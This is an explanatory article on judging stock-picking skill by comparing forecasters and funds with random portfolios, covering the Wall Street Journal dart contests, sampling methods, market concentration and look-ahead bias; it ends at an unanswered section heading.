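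If three stocks are equally volatile, each has a one in three chance of winning. The third stock's chance rises to 39.8% if it is twice as volatile as the others and to nearly 48% if it is ten times as volatile. It approaches 50% as volatility grows without limit, because an extremely volatile stock will usually finish either first or last. The limit is still 50% with eight contestants, though a stock as volatile as the others would win only one time in eight. A pick that tends to move opposite to the others has an even better chance.

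Higher volatility does not by itself raise the average return, so the incentive cannot explain why the professionals beat the darts over 142 contests. But the incentive does make their results noisier and more dependent on a few huge winners. Their best pick, the software company Quarterdeck, rose 244% in the first half of 1995. That added 61 points to the professionals' average for that contest and about 0.4 points to their average over all 142. By 1998 the stock had fallen from $11.625 to 37.5 cents.

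### The Sohn contests

The Journal's Heard on the Street column later revived the contest against fund managers who present their best ideas at the annual Sohn Investment Conference in New York, and the darts won both times.

In the first contest, which ended in April 2019, the columnists threw eight darts to pick stocks to buy and two to pick stocks to short (bet against). The Wall Street Journal's *Making Monkeys Out of the Wall Street Investment Gurus* reported that the darts beat the professionals by 27 percentage points and that only three of the twelve Sohn picks beat the S&P 500. Later articles, including *This Strategy Beat the World’s Top Hedge Funds*, put the margin at 22 points. In the second contest, from May 2023 to May 2024, twelve darts returned 80% and beat the professionals by 48 points, according to *The Random Path to Stock-Market Riches* (Jakab, 2024).

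One insurance company, Root, produced all of the darts' net gain in the second contest. If the twelve positions were equal in size, Root must have gained roughly 960%, while the other eleven together about broke even. The two sides also drew from different pools of stocks, since the managers' picks included Korean and Japanese companies, while the columnists threw darts at stock-market listings. Even with matched pools, managers without skill would lose to a single dart portfolio twice in a row about a quarter of the time. Jakab, one of the columnists, attributed the darts' victory to luck.

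### A thousand random portfolios

Stefaan Pauwels (2014) replaced the single dart portfolio with a full random baseline. He tested lists from the investment research company Morningstar, which follows a group of fund managers it calls the Ultimate Stock-Pickers. To qualify, managers must have long tenure and have beaten the market over the previous one, three, five and ten years. Each quarter, Morningstar publishes the ten stocks that rank highest among the group's purchases, holdings and sales.

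According to CXO Advisory's *Ultimate Stock-Pickers vs. Luck*, Pauwels compared each list with 1,000 portfolios of ten stocks drawn at random from the S&P 500 every quarter from November 2010 to September 2013. All portfolios were equal-weighted. To adjust for risk, he divided each quarterly return by the standard deviation of daily returns in that quarter.

| List | Cumulative return | How often random portfolios did better, after adjusting for volatility |
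|---|---|---|
| Top buys | 35.2% | 60% |
| Top holdings | 54.4% | 40% |
| Top sells | 45.9% | 56% |
| S&P 500 | 48.6% | |

The top buys' result looks ordinary compared with the random portfolios, because a typical list of ten stocks would have done only a little better. It looks like a failure against the index alone, which the top buys trailed by more than 13 points.

CXO Advisory interprets the figures as a little evidence that the managers could identify good stocks but timed their purchases badly. Even this may be too much to infer from fewer than a dozen quarters. A list chosen without skill would lose to the random portfolios half the time on average, and over eleven independent quarters that share would have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Both 40% and 60% are therefore little more than one standard deviation from the 50% expected by luck. The top holdings also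 included only 18 different stocks over the period, so their better result came from a few companies that the managers kept, and there were few new choices to test.

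## What should a random strategy have in common with the forecaster?

In the Wall Street Journal's contest, the stocks chosen by darts differed from the professionals' picks in risk, dividends and publicity, so the gap in performance reflected these differences as well as any skill at choosing stocks. Pauwels's test of the Morningstar lists isolated that skill better, because the random portfolios had the same format as the real lists and differed only in which stocks they contained.

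Comparing a forecaster with a random strategy tests only the choices that the strategy makes at random. If both buy on the same days, any skill at choosing those days helps both equally, so the comparison can't detect it. Matching the two removes unfair differences, but it also excludes some kinds of skill from the test.

| Feature | Skill that goes untested if the random strategy copies it | What can go wrong if it doesn't |
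|---|---|---|
| Eligible stocks | Knowing where to look | The random strategy buys stocks that the forecaster was not allowed to buy |
| Dates | Timing | The two sides face different markets |
| Number of picks | Deciding how far to diversify | Small portfolios have extreme results more often than large ones |
| Long or short | Telling rises from falls | A habitual optimist looks skilled in a rising market |
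| Holding period | Knowing when to sell | One side has more time to gain or lose |
| Weights | Betting more on the better ideas | One side concentrates its money and the other spreads it |
| Sector | Choosing industries | A boom in one industry looks like a talent for picking companies |
| Turnover | Knowing when to trade and when to do nothing | One side changes its holdings far more often |
| Trading costs | Trading cheaply | The random strategy trades for free |

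What a random strategy should have in common with the forecaster depends on what the forecaster claims to be good at. Suppose someone recommends five oil companies, which rise by 8% on average while all oil companies rise by 7% and the whole market by 2%. The recommendations beat random stocks from the whole market by six percentage points on average, but random oil companies by only one. An analyst assigned to cover the oil industry deserves credit only for the one point, but someone free to recommend any stock can reasonably claim all six.

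Even a carefully matched pool limits what a test can show. In the venture capital study, Knicker and colleagues drew the random deals from deals that investors in the data had made, so the average random result equals the average real one by construction. Their test can show whether some investors choose better than others, but not whether investors as a group choose better companies than those nobody funded. They also assume that every investor could have made any deal of the same year, industry and region, although a well-known firm may get offers that others never see.

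They ran a similar test on stock analysts, using about 460,000 earnings forecasts by 2,810 analysts from 2012 to 2019. For each company, year and forecasting horizon, they shuffled the errors among the analysts, so an analyst who followed unpredictable companies was compared with shuffled records that included errors on the same companies. The shuffled records looked much like the real ones, and the most accurate analysts did slightly worse than the best shuffled records. This test also compares analysts only with one another, so it does not show whether they forecast better than a simple rule would.

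A random strategy should rebalance as often as the forecaster does. Shin (2026), in *Which Portfolios?*, drew random portfolios of US stocks from 1967 to 2024 and managed the same stocks, with the same starting weights, in different ways. Some portfolios were left untouched for a year, while others were returned to their starting weights every day. Shin used them to test factor models, which explain a portfolio's return by its factor exposures. With frequent rebalancing, several of the models left widespread positive returns unexplained, even though the stocks were picked at random. An investor could easily mistake such a return in a real fund for skill.

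Giving the random strategies the same trading costs as the forecaster makes the comparison fair, but a forecaster who beats them may still do worse than an investor who buys and holds. If each purchase and each sale costs 0.25%, an investor who replaces the whole portfolio every month pays about 6% a year. Picks that beat random ones by 4% a year before costs would rank well against random strategies with the same costs, but would do worse than buying and holding the same pool of stocks. *Cramer vs. Pseudo-Cramer* (Burns, 2007), an analysis of stock tips from the television show Mad Money, warns that trading costs can easily overwhelm even quite good recommendations.

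### One record under three randomisations

Suppose a forecaster makes ten recommendations in ten different months, seven to buy and three to sell, each for one month. A buy scores the stock's return, and a sell scores the negative of the stock's return.

| Call | Direction | Stock's return | Average return of eligible stocks that month | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy | +9% | +6% | +9 |
| 2 | Buy | +4% | +5% | +4 |
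| 3 | Buy | +7% | +4% | +7 |
| 4 | Buy | −2% | +1% | −2 |
| 5 | Buy | +6% | +5% | +6 |
| 6 | Buy | +3% | +4% | +3 |
| 7 | Buy | +5% | +3% | +5 |
| 8 | Sell | −6% | −5% | +6 |
| 9 | Sell | −3% | −4% | +3 |
| 10 | Sell | +1% | −2% | −1 |

The average score is 4.0% a month, and eight of the ten calls were right. A tester can randomise the stock, the date or the direction, and leave the other two unchanged.

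| What chance decides | Average random score | Share of random versions that score at least 4.0% |
|---|---|---|
| The stock | 3.9% | 47% |
| The date | 0.3% | 3% |
| The direction | 1.0% | 2% |

Swapping the stock tests whether the forecaster chose well among the stocks available that month. Each call keeps its date and direction, but the tester replaces the stock with a random eligible one. A random buy in the first month earns 6% on average, a random sell in the eighth earns 5%, and the average across all ten calls is 3.9%. If stocks' returns in a given month have a standard deviation of 5 points around their average, the average of ten random picks has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The real score is almost exactly in the middle of the random scores, so this test shows no sign of skill at picking stocks.

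The result depends heavily on what other stocks did. If the eligible stocks had averaged zero in all ten months, the same ten scores would have beaten about 99.4% of the random versions.

To test timing, a random strategy can buy or sell the same stocks as the forecaster, but in months drawn at random from, say, a five-year period. Suppose each stock rose by 0.8% in an average month, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Seven buys and three sells on random dates would earn 0.3% on average, and only about 3% of random versions would reach 4.0%.

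The date swap can be unfair to a forecaster who recommends stocks after they have risen. A stock that doubled in the year before the call gained 5.9% a month during that year. If it gained 0.8% a month in the other four years, its average over all five is 1.8%, so the rise before the call adds a percentage point to the baseline. Drawing only dates after the call avoids this but leaves fewer months. If several calls share a date, the tester should move them together.

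Shuffling the directions tests whether the forecaster could tell rises from falls. The tester keeps the same stocks and dates but assigns the seven buys and three sells at random. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so the tester can check them all without a simulation. Only two reach 4.0%, the forecaster's own and a better one that sells the fourth stock instead of the tenth. If the tester tossed a coin for each call instead, an even smaller share would reach 4.0%, 6 in 1,024, but the random calls would not keep the forecaster's lean toward buying. The shuffle would be useless if all ten calls had been buys, because there would be only one arrangement.

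This forecaster seems to have known when the market would rise and fall, but not which stocks would do better than others. A follower who bought or sold the whole pool of stocks on the forecaster's dates would have earned 3.9% a month, nearly as much as by following the recommendations. However, the evidence for timing comes from only ten calls.

### Burns's case for constrained random portfolios

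A fund is harder to match than a list of calls, because its manager makes many connected decisions under a set of limits. Patrick Burns, who develops the random-portfolio program Portfolio Probe, has long argued for copying those limits. In *Performance Measurement via Random Portfolios* (2004), he proposed comparing a fund with random portfolios that obey the same limits but are not chosen to perform well. He criticised the usual measure, the information ratio, which is a fund's average return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return.

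Portfolio Probe's *Performance measurement is about decisions* gives the example of a hypothetical fund that holds S&P 500 stocks and returned 17.9% in 2010. The fund beat the index, but the index is a single result, so it doesn't show how much returns vary by luck. Returns also vary among similar funds, but that variation mixes skill and luck in unknown proportions. Random portfolios with the same limits as the fund differ only by luck. In the example, the limits were no short selling, no more than 5% in any one stock, and no more than 30% in the ten largest holdings. Compared with these random portfolios, the fund's 17.9% was unremarkable.

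Pouchkarev similarly complains in the thesis *Performance Evaluation of Constrained Portfolios* that evaluators judge managers' results against a peer group or a few benchmarks, even though managers choose from the full range of portfolios open to them.

Burns next divided the manager's decisions into those made before 2010 and those made during it. He compared the opening portfolio's return over the year with the returns of random portfolios that also stayed unchanged. He compared the trading with random trades that started from the fund's actual holdings, obeyed its limits and matched its turnover. The opening portfolio did badly and the trading did well, so the overall result had looked ordinary. But when Burns measured the same trades by how the resulting portfolio did in the first half of 2011, they were slightly worse than random trades.

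Copying more of the record does not always improve the test. Burns (2010), in *Goldilocks and the 3 Little Pigs*, tried random paths that began at the fund's opening portfolio and ended at its closing one. He couldn't say what skill this measured. The skill resembled market timing, but the manager had never planned to finish with that particular portfolio, and Burns called the method a toy. The closing portfolio results from the decisions being tested, so copying it removes part of what the tester wants to measure.

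The same problem arises with constraints. *Random Portfolio Benchmarking*, from the software vendor Portfolio Optimizer, cites a view that an investment strategy is essentially a set of constraints that should exclude poorly performing choices. If a client forbids a fund to hold bank stocks, the random portfolios should exclude them too. But if the manager adopted that rule just before a banking crisis, and the random portfolios followed it too, the test would give the manager no credit for that decision. The tester therefore has to find out who set each limit.

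In *Burns on Cramer* (2007), a reply on a finance mailing list, Burns answered a correspondent who objected to the whole approach and thought that the only reasonable way to judge managers was against their stated goals. Burns asked whether someone choosing a poker player to back would look only at the player's winnings, or at how well the player had done with the hands dealt. Judging managers by their goals and judging them by their skill are both sensible, but for different purposes. A pension fund that needs 5% a year has good reason to ask whether it got 5%. But in a boom, almost any manager would have met that goal, so meeting it is poor evidence that the manager will meet it again.

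Roberto Stein's *Not fooled by randomness* (2014) applied random trading to 20 US stock funds, with data from 2005 to 2010. It found skill in a few managers, but fees and expenses took away the value their skill added. Stein considered the method more powerful and easier to interpret than tests based on factor models. Portfolio Probe's *Not fooled by randomness* (2012), a review of the paper before its publication, found reasonably good evidence of skill for at least one fund, and much less after expenses. Two funds seemed to have negative skill. A test that wrongly finds skill 5% of the time would on average pick out one of 20 unskilled funds, so one success in 20 is not much evidence of skill.

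### How to draw a portfolio that obeys the rules

A portfolio of $n$ stocks has weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, which are the shares of its money in each stock. If the fund can't bet against stocks or borrow, each weight is zero or more and the weights add up to one.

The simplest method is to pick stocks at random and put the same amount into each. If the weights should vary too, the usual aim is a uniform draw, in which every permitted set of weights is equally likely. One correct method is to give every stock a random number between 0 and 1, take the negative logarithm of each number, and divide each result by their total. Without the logarithm, a three-stock portfolio close to an equal split is 27 times as likely as one with nearly everything in one stock.

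The computer can handle extra limits by rejection, which means drawing a portfolio by the simple method and discarding it if it breaks any limit. The remaining portfolios are uniformly distributed over the permitted ones. With three stocks and a maximum of 50% in each, one draw in four is kept. With many stocks, permitted draws can become too rare for this to be practical. Bachelard and colleagues cite a calculation that drawing random points from a sphere until one lands in the largest cube that fits inside it takes about 1.5 tries in two dimensions and $10^{30}$ in 100.

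In the example of stocks A, B and C with the 50% maximum, hit-and-run avoids the waste by moving from one permitted portfolio to another.

1. Start from any permitted portfolio, such as 40% in A, 35% in B and 25% in C.
2. Choose a random direction, meaning a pattern of trades in which purchases and sales balance. It might put two points into A for every point it takes out of B and every point it takes out of C.
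3. Find how far the portfolio can go along that line, forwards and backwards, before it breaks a limit. Going forwards, A reaches its maximum at 50/30/20. Going backwards, B reaches its maximum at 10/50/40.
4. Choose a point at random between these two ends, with every point equally likely. Halfway would be 30/40/30.
5. Repeat from the new portfolio.

Each portfolio resembles the one before, so the tester usually discards the early ones and runs the walk long enough that its starting point has little effect. An appendix to *A weighted belief-propagation algorithm to estimate volume-related properties of random polytopes* (2012) cites proofs that the sequence converges to a uniform draw, but describes the method as rather slow. Tight limits make it slower because they leave a long, narrow region in which most steps are short. Bachelard and colleagues therefore recommend stretching the region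 into a rounder shape before sampling. They also describe faster walks, such as one that bounces off the limits like a billiard ball.

Hit-and-run needs a region of allowed portfolios without gaps. A limit of 30 holdings creates gaps, because a portfolio halfway between two allowed portfolios may hold 60 stocks. Portfolio Optimizer describes search programs that start from random guesses and reduce the violations until a portfolio satisfies every limit, but their draws are not uniform. When the number of stocks is the only limit, drawing the stocks first and then their weights is easier.

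### The thin shell

When there are many stocks, even perfectly uniform draws cover little of the range from highly diversified to highly concentrated portfolios. Bachelard and colleagues point out that nearly all the draws lie in a thin shell around the equal-weighted portfolio.

For uniform weights, the average squared distance from equal weighting is

$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i-\frac1n\right)^2\right]=\frac{n-1}{n(n+1)}\approx\frac1n.$$

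With 500 stocks, the typical distance is about 0.045, and nearly all draws fall between 0.04 and 0.05. A portfolio with everything in one stock is at a distance of almost 1. Random draws are rarely concentrated because that would require hundreds of weights to be unusually small at the same time.

In a uniform draw of weights for $n$ stocks, the chance that a given stock's weight exceeds $c$ is $(1-c)^{n-1}$. For 500 stocks and a weight of 5%, this is about 8 in a trillion, so the chance that any of the 500 exceeds 5% is about 4 in a billion. In recent years, the largest companies in the S&P 500 have each made up more than 5% of it. A uniform draw would therefore practically never produce a portfolio as concentrated as the index, let alone a fund with ten large bets. Bachelard and colleagues call it misleading to liken random portfolios to a list of everything the manager could have held.

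Random portfolios that are more diversified than the manager's can make luck look like skill. Suppose the annual returns of 500 stocks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The returns of uniform random portfolios of all 500 will have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, while those of unskilled managers who each hold 30 random stocks in equal amounts will have one of about 5.3 points. About a third of these managers would beat 95% of the random portfolios, compared with one in twenty in a fair test.

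Drawing random portfolios of 30 stocks corrects this error. Bachelard and colleagues still object that portfolios of 30 equal positions are also very similar to one another and cover only a small part of what a manager could do. They add that a tester could adjust how much the weights vary until the test gave the desired result. They therefore accept random portfolios for description and for studying how a portfolio's characteristics relate to its return, but reject them for significance tests.

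The objection largely doesn't apply to a closely matched swap, because the swap tests something narrower. In the example of ten recommendations, each random version also consists of ten equal bets, so it is exactly as concentrated as the real record and has no distribution of weights to adjust.

The swap still assumes that a forecaster without skill would be equally likely to name any stock in the pool. Real people prefer companies they have heard of, which tend to be large. In a period when large companies do well, that habit would produce a small p-value without any skill. The tester can draw replacements from companies of similar size, or repeat the test with several reasonable pools and publish all the results. If the p-value is small with only one of the pools, the choice of pool is probably the reason.

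For whole funds, the criticism is harder to answer. Burns's random trades start from the fund's real holdings, so they begin with the fund's own concentration. But Burns expected even small random changes to move a portfolio toward the centre of the set of permitted portfolios. In his example from 2008, turnover was 400% a year, counting both purchases and sales, enough to replace the whole portfolio twice. The random returns in that example were also not centred where he expected, and the only explanation he had was the year's volatility. A fund's rank among such portfolios is informative, but its p-value depends on how random trading spreads the money, which no fund's rules specify.

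## Why do random portfolios sometimes beat the market and sometimes trail it?

Nearly every randomly drawn portfolio of US stocks beat the market index over the half century to 2012, but none of 10,000 did over the three years to the end of 2025. The simulated investors had no skill in either period, so the difference comes from how the market changed and how random portfolios divide money among stocks. A tester who ignores this difference will credit ordinary managers with skill in some years and overlook the skill of good managers in others.

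### The monkey's advantage

In *The Surprising Alpha From Malkiel's Monkey and Upside-Down Strategies*, Arnott, Hsu and colleagues (2013) simulated Burton Malkiel's blindfolded monkey by picking 30 of the 1,000 largest US companies at random for each year from 1964 to 2012 and putting the same amount of money into each. In 96 of 100 simulations, the random portfolios matched or beat the cap-weighted market, and the average advantage was 1.6 percentage points a year. An equal-weighted portfolio of all 1,000 companies beat the market by 1.8 points.

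The calculation leaves out trading costs. Drawing 30 new stocks every year replaces almost the whole portfolio, so if each purchase and each sale cost 0.25%, trading would reduce returns by about half a percentage point a year, nearly a third of the advantage. The 100 records also aren't independent, because they all cover the same 49 years and nearly all favor the same kinds of stock. The 96 successes therefore show that favoring those stocks worked in that period, but not that it will work in the next.

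Arnott and colleagues ran the same comparison on strategies that had a reason behind them. Strategies that put more money into riskier stocks, on the theory that investors earn a reward for taking risk, beat the market by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, depending on the measure of risk. When the researchers inverted the weights, so that the safest stocks got the most money, the advantage rose to 2.8–3.8 points. Weighting companies by their earnings growth also beat the market, and so did the inverted version. If the reasoning behind a strategy had produced its returns, the opposite strategy should have trailed the market.

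An identity in the paper's appendix explains the paradox. If a portfolio holds $n$ stocks with weights $w_i$ and returns $r_i$, its return is

$$R = \bar r + n\,\mathrm{cov}(w_i, r_i),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average return of the stocks and the covariance measures whether the stocks with larger weights had higher returns. When the weights have nothing to do with later returns, the covariance is about zero and the portfolio earns the average stock's return. Turning such weights upside down gives another set that has nothing to do with returns, so the inverted portfolio earns about the same.

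Unlike a random portfolio, the market index weights companies by size. Suppose three companies make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a market and return 4%, 8% and 12%. A random pick earns 8% on average, but the market earns only 6%. If the returns are reversed, the random pick still earns 8% on average, but the market earns 10%. Random portfolios therefore beat the market when the largest companies do worse than the rest, and trail it when the largest companies do better.

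### Why the largest companies returned less

From 1964 to 2012, random portfolios leaned toward small companies and toward cheap ones, whose prices were low relative to measures such as book value. The lean toward cheap stocks appeared in 99 of the 100 simulated records. A standard model that adjusts for the market, company size, cheapness and recent price trends explained essentially all of their advantage over the market.

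Arnott and colleagues argue that prices contain errors. If investors overestimate a company, its price is too high, and a cap-weighted index holds too much of it. When the price falls back, the index loses more than a portfolio whose weights ignore price. Arnott and colleagues also mention a rival view, that small and cheap companies carry hidden risks for which investors demand a higher return, but they don't decide between the two explanations.

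Banner, Fernholz and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at the investment firm Intech, dispute in *Diversification, Volatility, and Surprising Alpha* that smaller companies grew faster. They ranked the 1,000 largest companies by size on each trading day and found that the compound growth rate was about the same at every rank. They attribute the advantage of random portfolios to diversification. Suppose that stock A rises by 50% and stock B falls by a third in one year, and the reverse happens in the next. Each stock ends where it began, but an investor who splits the money evenly between them at the start of every year gains 8.3% a year. The gain is larger when the stocks are more volatile, and smaller companies' stocks usually are.

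In the simulations, portfolios with random weights beat the market by 1.86 percentage points a year. About 1.95 points came from this diversification effect and only 0.08 from faster growth of the stocks (the parts don't add up exactly because the calculation uses estimates). A portfolio that put more than the index into the largest companies trailed the market by 1.66 points a year.

The two explanations are closely related. *It's Easy to Beat the Market* (Levy, 2016) reports that, between 1927 and 2014, the largest tenth of the 500 biggest US stocks returned an average of 0.84% a month, with a standard deviation of 6.89%. The smallest tenth returned 1.06%, with a standard deviation of 9.95%. Compound growth is approximately the average return minus half the variance, which gives about 0.60% a month for the largest and 0.57% for the smallest. The smaller companies had higher average returns,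 but their volatility cancelled the benefit for anyone who held just one of them. Spreading the money across many of them removes much of the volatility and keeps the higher average.

Levy also checked whether the index lagged because its weights are uneven. He shuffled the market's own weights among the 500 stocks at random, so a small company might get the weight of the largest. These portfolios earned 0.97% a month, almost the same as equal weighting (0.98%) and more than the market (0.90%). The index fell behind because its largest weights were on the largest companies.

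### What changed by 2025

In January 2026, Luc Dumontier and Joan Serfaty updated the experiment in *Malkiel's monkeys*. They work for the asset manager iM Global Partner, which has an interest in showing that active managers are better than they look. They drew 10,000 portfolios of 30 stocks from the 500 largest US companies, rather than the largest 1,000, and redrew them every year from the end of 1990. The table gives the median result relative to the market, first with equal weights and then with the stocks weighted by company size. The last column compares a manager who trailed the market by 5 points with the equal-weighted median.

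| Year | Equal-weighted random portfolios | Cap-weighted random portfolios | Manager 5 points behind the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | +22.1 | +4.8 | 27.1 points below the median |
| 2023 | −13.6 | −7.5 | 8.6 points above |
| 2024 | −5.5 | −4.3 | 0.5 points above |
| 2025 | −11.3 | −3.5 | 6.3 points above |

Nearly all the equal-weighted portfolios beat the market in 2009, but only 1% did in 2023 and 3% in 2025. Compared with random portfolios, trailing the market by 5 points was a very poor result in 2009, a typical one in 2024, and a fairly good one in 2023 and 2025. A manager who beat the market by 5 points in 2009 would still have been 17 points behind the typical random portfolio.

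Dumontier and Serfaty say that a manager with 30 equal positions should count as skilled for beating the market by more than 22.1 points in 2009, or for trailing it by less than 11.3 in 2025. This standard is too lenient because those thresholds are the medians for random portfolios, so half of all random portfolios would meet it. If the random results for 2025 follow a bell curve, the 3% that beat the market imply a standard deviation of about 6 points. A manager who trailed by 5 points would then have beaten about 85% of the random portfolios. A manager would have had to trail by no more than about 1.5 points to beat 95% of them.

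The shift came from the rise of a few very large companies. Haghani and White (2026), in *Concentrating on Concentration*, put the share of seven technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, at just over 30% of the US stock market's value. A random portfolio of 30 equal positions drawn from 500 companies holds an average of only 1.4% in these seven, and 65% of such portfolios hold none of them. If the seven beat the other companies by 20 percentage points in a year, and the others all did about equally well, the average random portfolio would trail the market by 5.7 points.

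A common way to measure concentration is the effective number of holdings, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 500 for 500 equally weighted companies. If seven companies each made up 5% of the market and the others shared the remaining 65% equally, it would be about 54. Dumontier and Serfaty found that at the end of 2025 this number was close to half its level at the peak of the technology bubble in March 2000. Only 19% of stocks had beaten the market over the previous three years, so a random draw of 30 stocks would contain about six that had.

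Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, express the effect of concentration as a formula. If $V$ is the value of an equal-weighted portfolio divided by the value of the market portfolio, and $\mu_i$ is each company's share of the market, then

$$\log\frac{V_{\text{end}}}{V_{\text{start}}} = D_{\text{end}} - D_{\text{start}} + G, \qquad D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i .$$

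$D$ measures diversity and is highest when all companies are the same size. $G$, the benefit of diversification that Banner and colleagues describe, reflects how much the stocks move relative to one another and is never negative. The formula is approximate in practice because companies enter and leave the index.

Suppose a market has two companies, worth $60 billion and $40 billion, and an investor puts half the money into each. If the larger company grows to $80 billion while the smaller stays the same, the market gains 20% and the investor 16.7%. In logarithmic terms, which are close to percentages here, the loss of diversity lowers the investor's return relative to the market by 3.8 points and $G$ raises it by 1.0. If the smaller company grows to $60 billion instead, the market again gains 20% but the investor gains 25%, and the change in diversity and $G$ each contribute about 2 points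 to the investor's lead.

$G$ gradually puts the equal-weighted portfolio ahead when concentration has no clear trend. But when concentration rises for years, the fall in $D$ can outweigh $G$, as it did in the late 1990s and again during the AI boom.

Concentration can also reverse quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 had outperformed its equal-weighted version throughout 2025. By late August 2026, equal-weighted funds were up almost 16% for the year and ahead of the ordinary index, according to Estrada's *Why ‘equal weight’ S&P 500 funds are having a moment* (2026). In October the equal-weighted index beat the ordinary one by 5.7 points, its largest monthly lead since April 2009, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026), which cites the market newsletter The Kobeissi Letter. A manager with 30 equal positions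 who looked poor against the index in 2025 may look good against it in 2026 without choosing stocks any better.

### Portfolios chosen by letter

The letter portfolios that Bachelard and colleagues built show how convincing this effect can look in a conventional test. They adjusted the portfolios every three months, using only companies in the S&P 500 at the time. The Z portfolio beat the index by 6.2% a year, and its Sharpe ratio was significantly higher than the index's in a standard test at the 5% level.

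The portfolios for all 26 letters beat the index, so Z's result wasn't due to anything special about the letter. A portfolio that ignored company size was likely to do well because the period began near the peak of the technology bubble, when the largest companies were about to fall behind. Z was probably the most extreme because few company names contain it, and a portfolio of few stocks can return much more or less than the average. Q, another rare letter, was also an outlier.

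After the researchers adjusted for six factors, including company size and cheapness, every letter except Q still had a positive and statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that the model leaves unexplained. A tester who trusted the model would have mistaken these alphas for skill. A second model with 13 factors gave similar alphas but often attributed the returns to different factors.

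Bachelard and colleagues found that random portfolios with more Zs in their company names did not earn higher returns. As a check, they ran the same test on momentum, a stock's return over the previous year excluding the latest month, and found a correlation of 0.31 between a portfolio's momentum and its return. Random portfolios can therefore test whether a particular characteristic goes with higher returns, even when every strategy looks skilful compared with the index.

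### Which portfolio has no skill?

From 2000 to 2022 the index did worse than most equal-weighted random portfolios, so a significance test would lead to the strange conclusion that the average investor does worse than chance. When Bachelard and colleagues centred the random portfolios on the cap-weighted index instead, the index looked typical and the equal-weighted portfolio looked unusual.

Either an equal-weighted or a cap-weighted portfolio can reasonably represent no skill. An equal-weighted portfolio suits someone who has no opinion about any company. A cap-weighted portfolio is what investors hold on average, weighted by how much money each has invested.

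Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, gives the best-known argument for the second view. He calls investors passive if they hold every stock in the same proportion as the market, and active otherwise. If a market worth $100 billion gains 10%, or $10 billion, passive investors with $40 billion gain $4 billion. The active investors, who have the other $60 billion, must gain the remaining $6 billion, which is also 10%. The average active dollar therefore earns the same as the average passive dollar before costs, and less after costs because active management is more expensive.

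By this definition an equal-weighted random portfolio is active, so when it beats the market, other active investors must trail it. If $20 billion of the active money is in random portfolios that gain 12%, the other $40 billion gains only 9%. The investors who trail hold even more of the largest companies than the index does, like the portfolio that lost 1.66 points a year in Banner and colleagues' simulation.

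The arithmetic is compatible with 96 of 100 random portfolios beating the market because it applies to the average dollar invested, while the simulation gives each portfolio equal weight. Investors cannot all hold equal-weighted portfolios at current prices. If one company is worth $90 billion and another $10 billion, they can't all put half their money in the smaller one, because that would require $50 billion of its shares.

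Sharpe warned that counting every manager equally in an average creates the same bias. Managers with less money tend to favour smaller companies, so the average does well when small companies do well and badly when they don't. He recommended comparing a manager with a feasible passive alternative chosen before the period begins.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that the market changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and indexes add and drop stocks, so passive investors have to trade too. If they buy new shares at higher prices than active investors paid, active investors as a group can beat them before costs. Pedersen, a principal at the investment firm AQR, thinks the effect could be modest but noticeable. His objection weakens Sharpe's equality, but it doesn't help a tester choose which random portfolios to draw.

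Levy disagrees with Sharpe and argues that the market is a poor benchmark. He gave random starting weights to the 500 largest stocks and held them for five years without trading, repeating this for every starting month from 1927 that left a full five years before the end of 2014. The random portfolios had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market 69% of the time. Levy takes this as evidence that the index is inefficient and that active managers who lose to it are even worse than people think. But his 9,960 comparisons overlap heavily, since 88 years contain only 17 separate five-year periods, so he greatly overstates the statistical certainty. His data also end in 2014, before most of the recent rise in concentration.

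When testing a list of stock picks, the tester can choose either baseline by changing each stock's odds of being drawn. If every stock has the same chance, the random portfolios' returns centre on the equal-weighted average. If each stock's chance is proportional to its company's market value, and repeats are allowed, the portfolios earn the market's return on average, even though each consists of equal-sized bets.

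The manager who trailed the market by 5 points in 2025 would beat about 85% of the first kind of random portfolio but do worse than the average portfolio of the second kind. Comparison with the first kind shows whether the manager chose better than someone equally likely to pick any company, so it suits a forecaster who searches the whole list for overlooked companies. Comparison with the second kind shows whether the manager chose better than someone who invests where most of the money already is, so it suits a forecaster who mostly recommends famous companies.

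### Stock lists drawn up with hindsight

A random baseline also depends on when someone drew up the list of eligible stocks. Suppose an investor in December 2006 tests a strategy on the previous six years using the current members of the S&P 500. The list excludes companies that collapsed in 2002 and includes companies that have since grown enough to join. This is a form of look-ahead bias, since nobody could have known the list in 2001.

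Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect with two portfolios that put equal amounts into 500 stocks in January 2001 and held them until the end of 2006. The portfolio of index members at the start returned 2.3% a year, while the portfolio of index members at the end returned 6.4%. A longer test compared the 500 largest US companies at the start and end of each decade from 1927 to 2006. The companies that were largest at the end did better in every decade, by as much as 8 percentage points a year, although the gap in the first two decades was small enough to be chance.

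A handful of random strategies then traded the hindsight list from 2001 to 2006. Each bought randomly chosen stocks at random times, held them for an average of nine days and kept about 80% of its money invested. These strategies earned an average of 9.1% a year, give or take about 4 percentage points, while the S&P 500 index did slightly worse than the 2.3% portfolio. Any real strategy that returned 9% a year on this list would have looked excellent next to the index, but random trading did just as well.

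Daniel and colleagues therefore propose testing a strategy against random strategies that trade the same data, with similar leverage, turnover and time in the market. The flawed stock list raises the returns of both, so the comparison removes much of the bias even if the tester doesn't know about the flaw. If the random strategies beat the index by an implausible margin, the list may be flawed, although equal weighting alone can produce such a margin in a year like 2009. To distinguish the two causes, the tester can compare the random strategies with an equal-weighted portfolio of the stocks that were eligible at the start.

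Comparing a strategy with random trading on the same data does not correct for survivorship bias if the strategy benefits from that bias more than random trading does. Suppose a rule buys stocks that have just halved in price. On a list drawn up in 2006, most stocks that halved in 2002 are there because they later recovered, while many that never recovered have dropped off. The rule would therefore do much better than random purchases from the same list and get a small p-value, even if it had no value in real time. To avoid this, the tester still needs a list of the stocks that were eligible on each date.

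## How many random strategies must be simulated?

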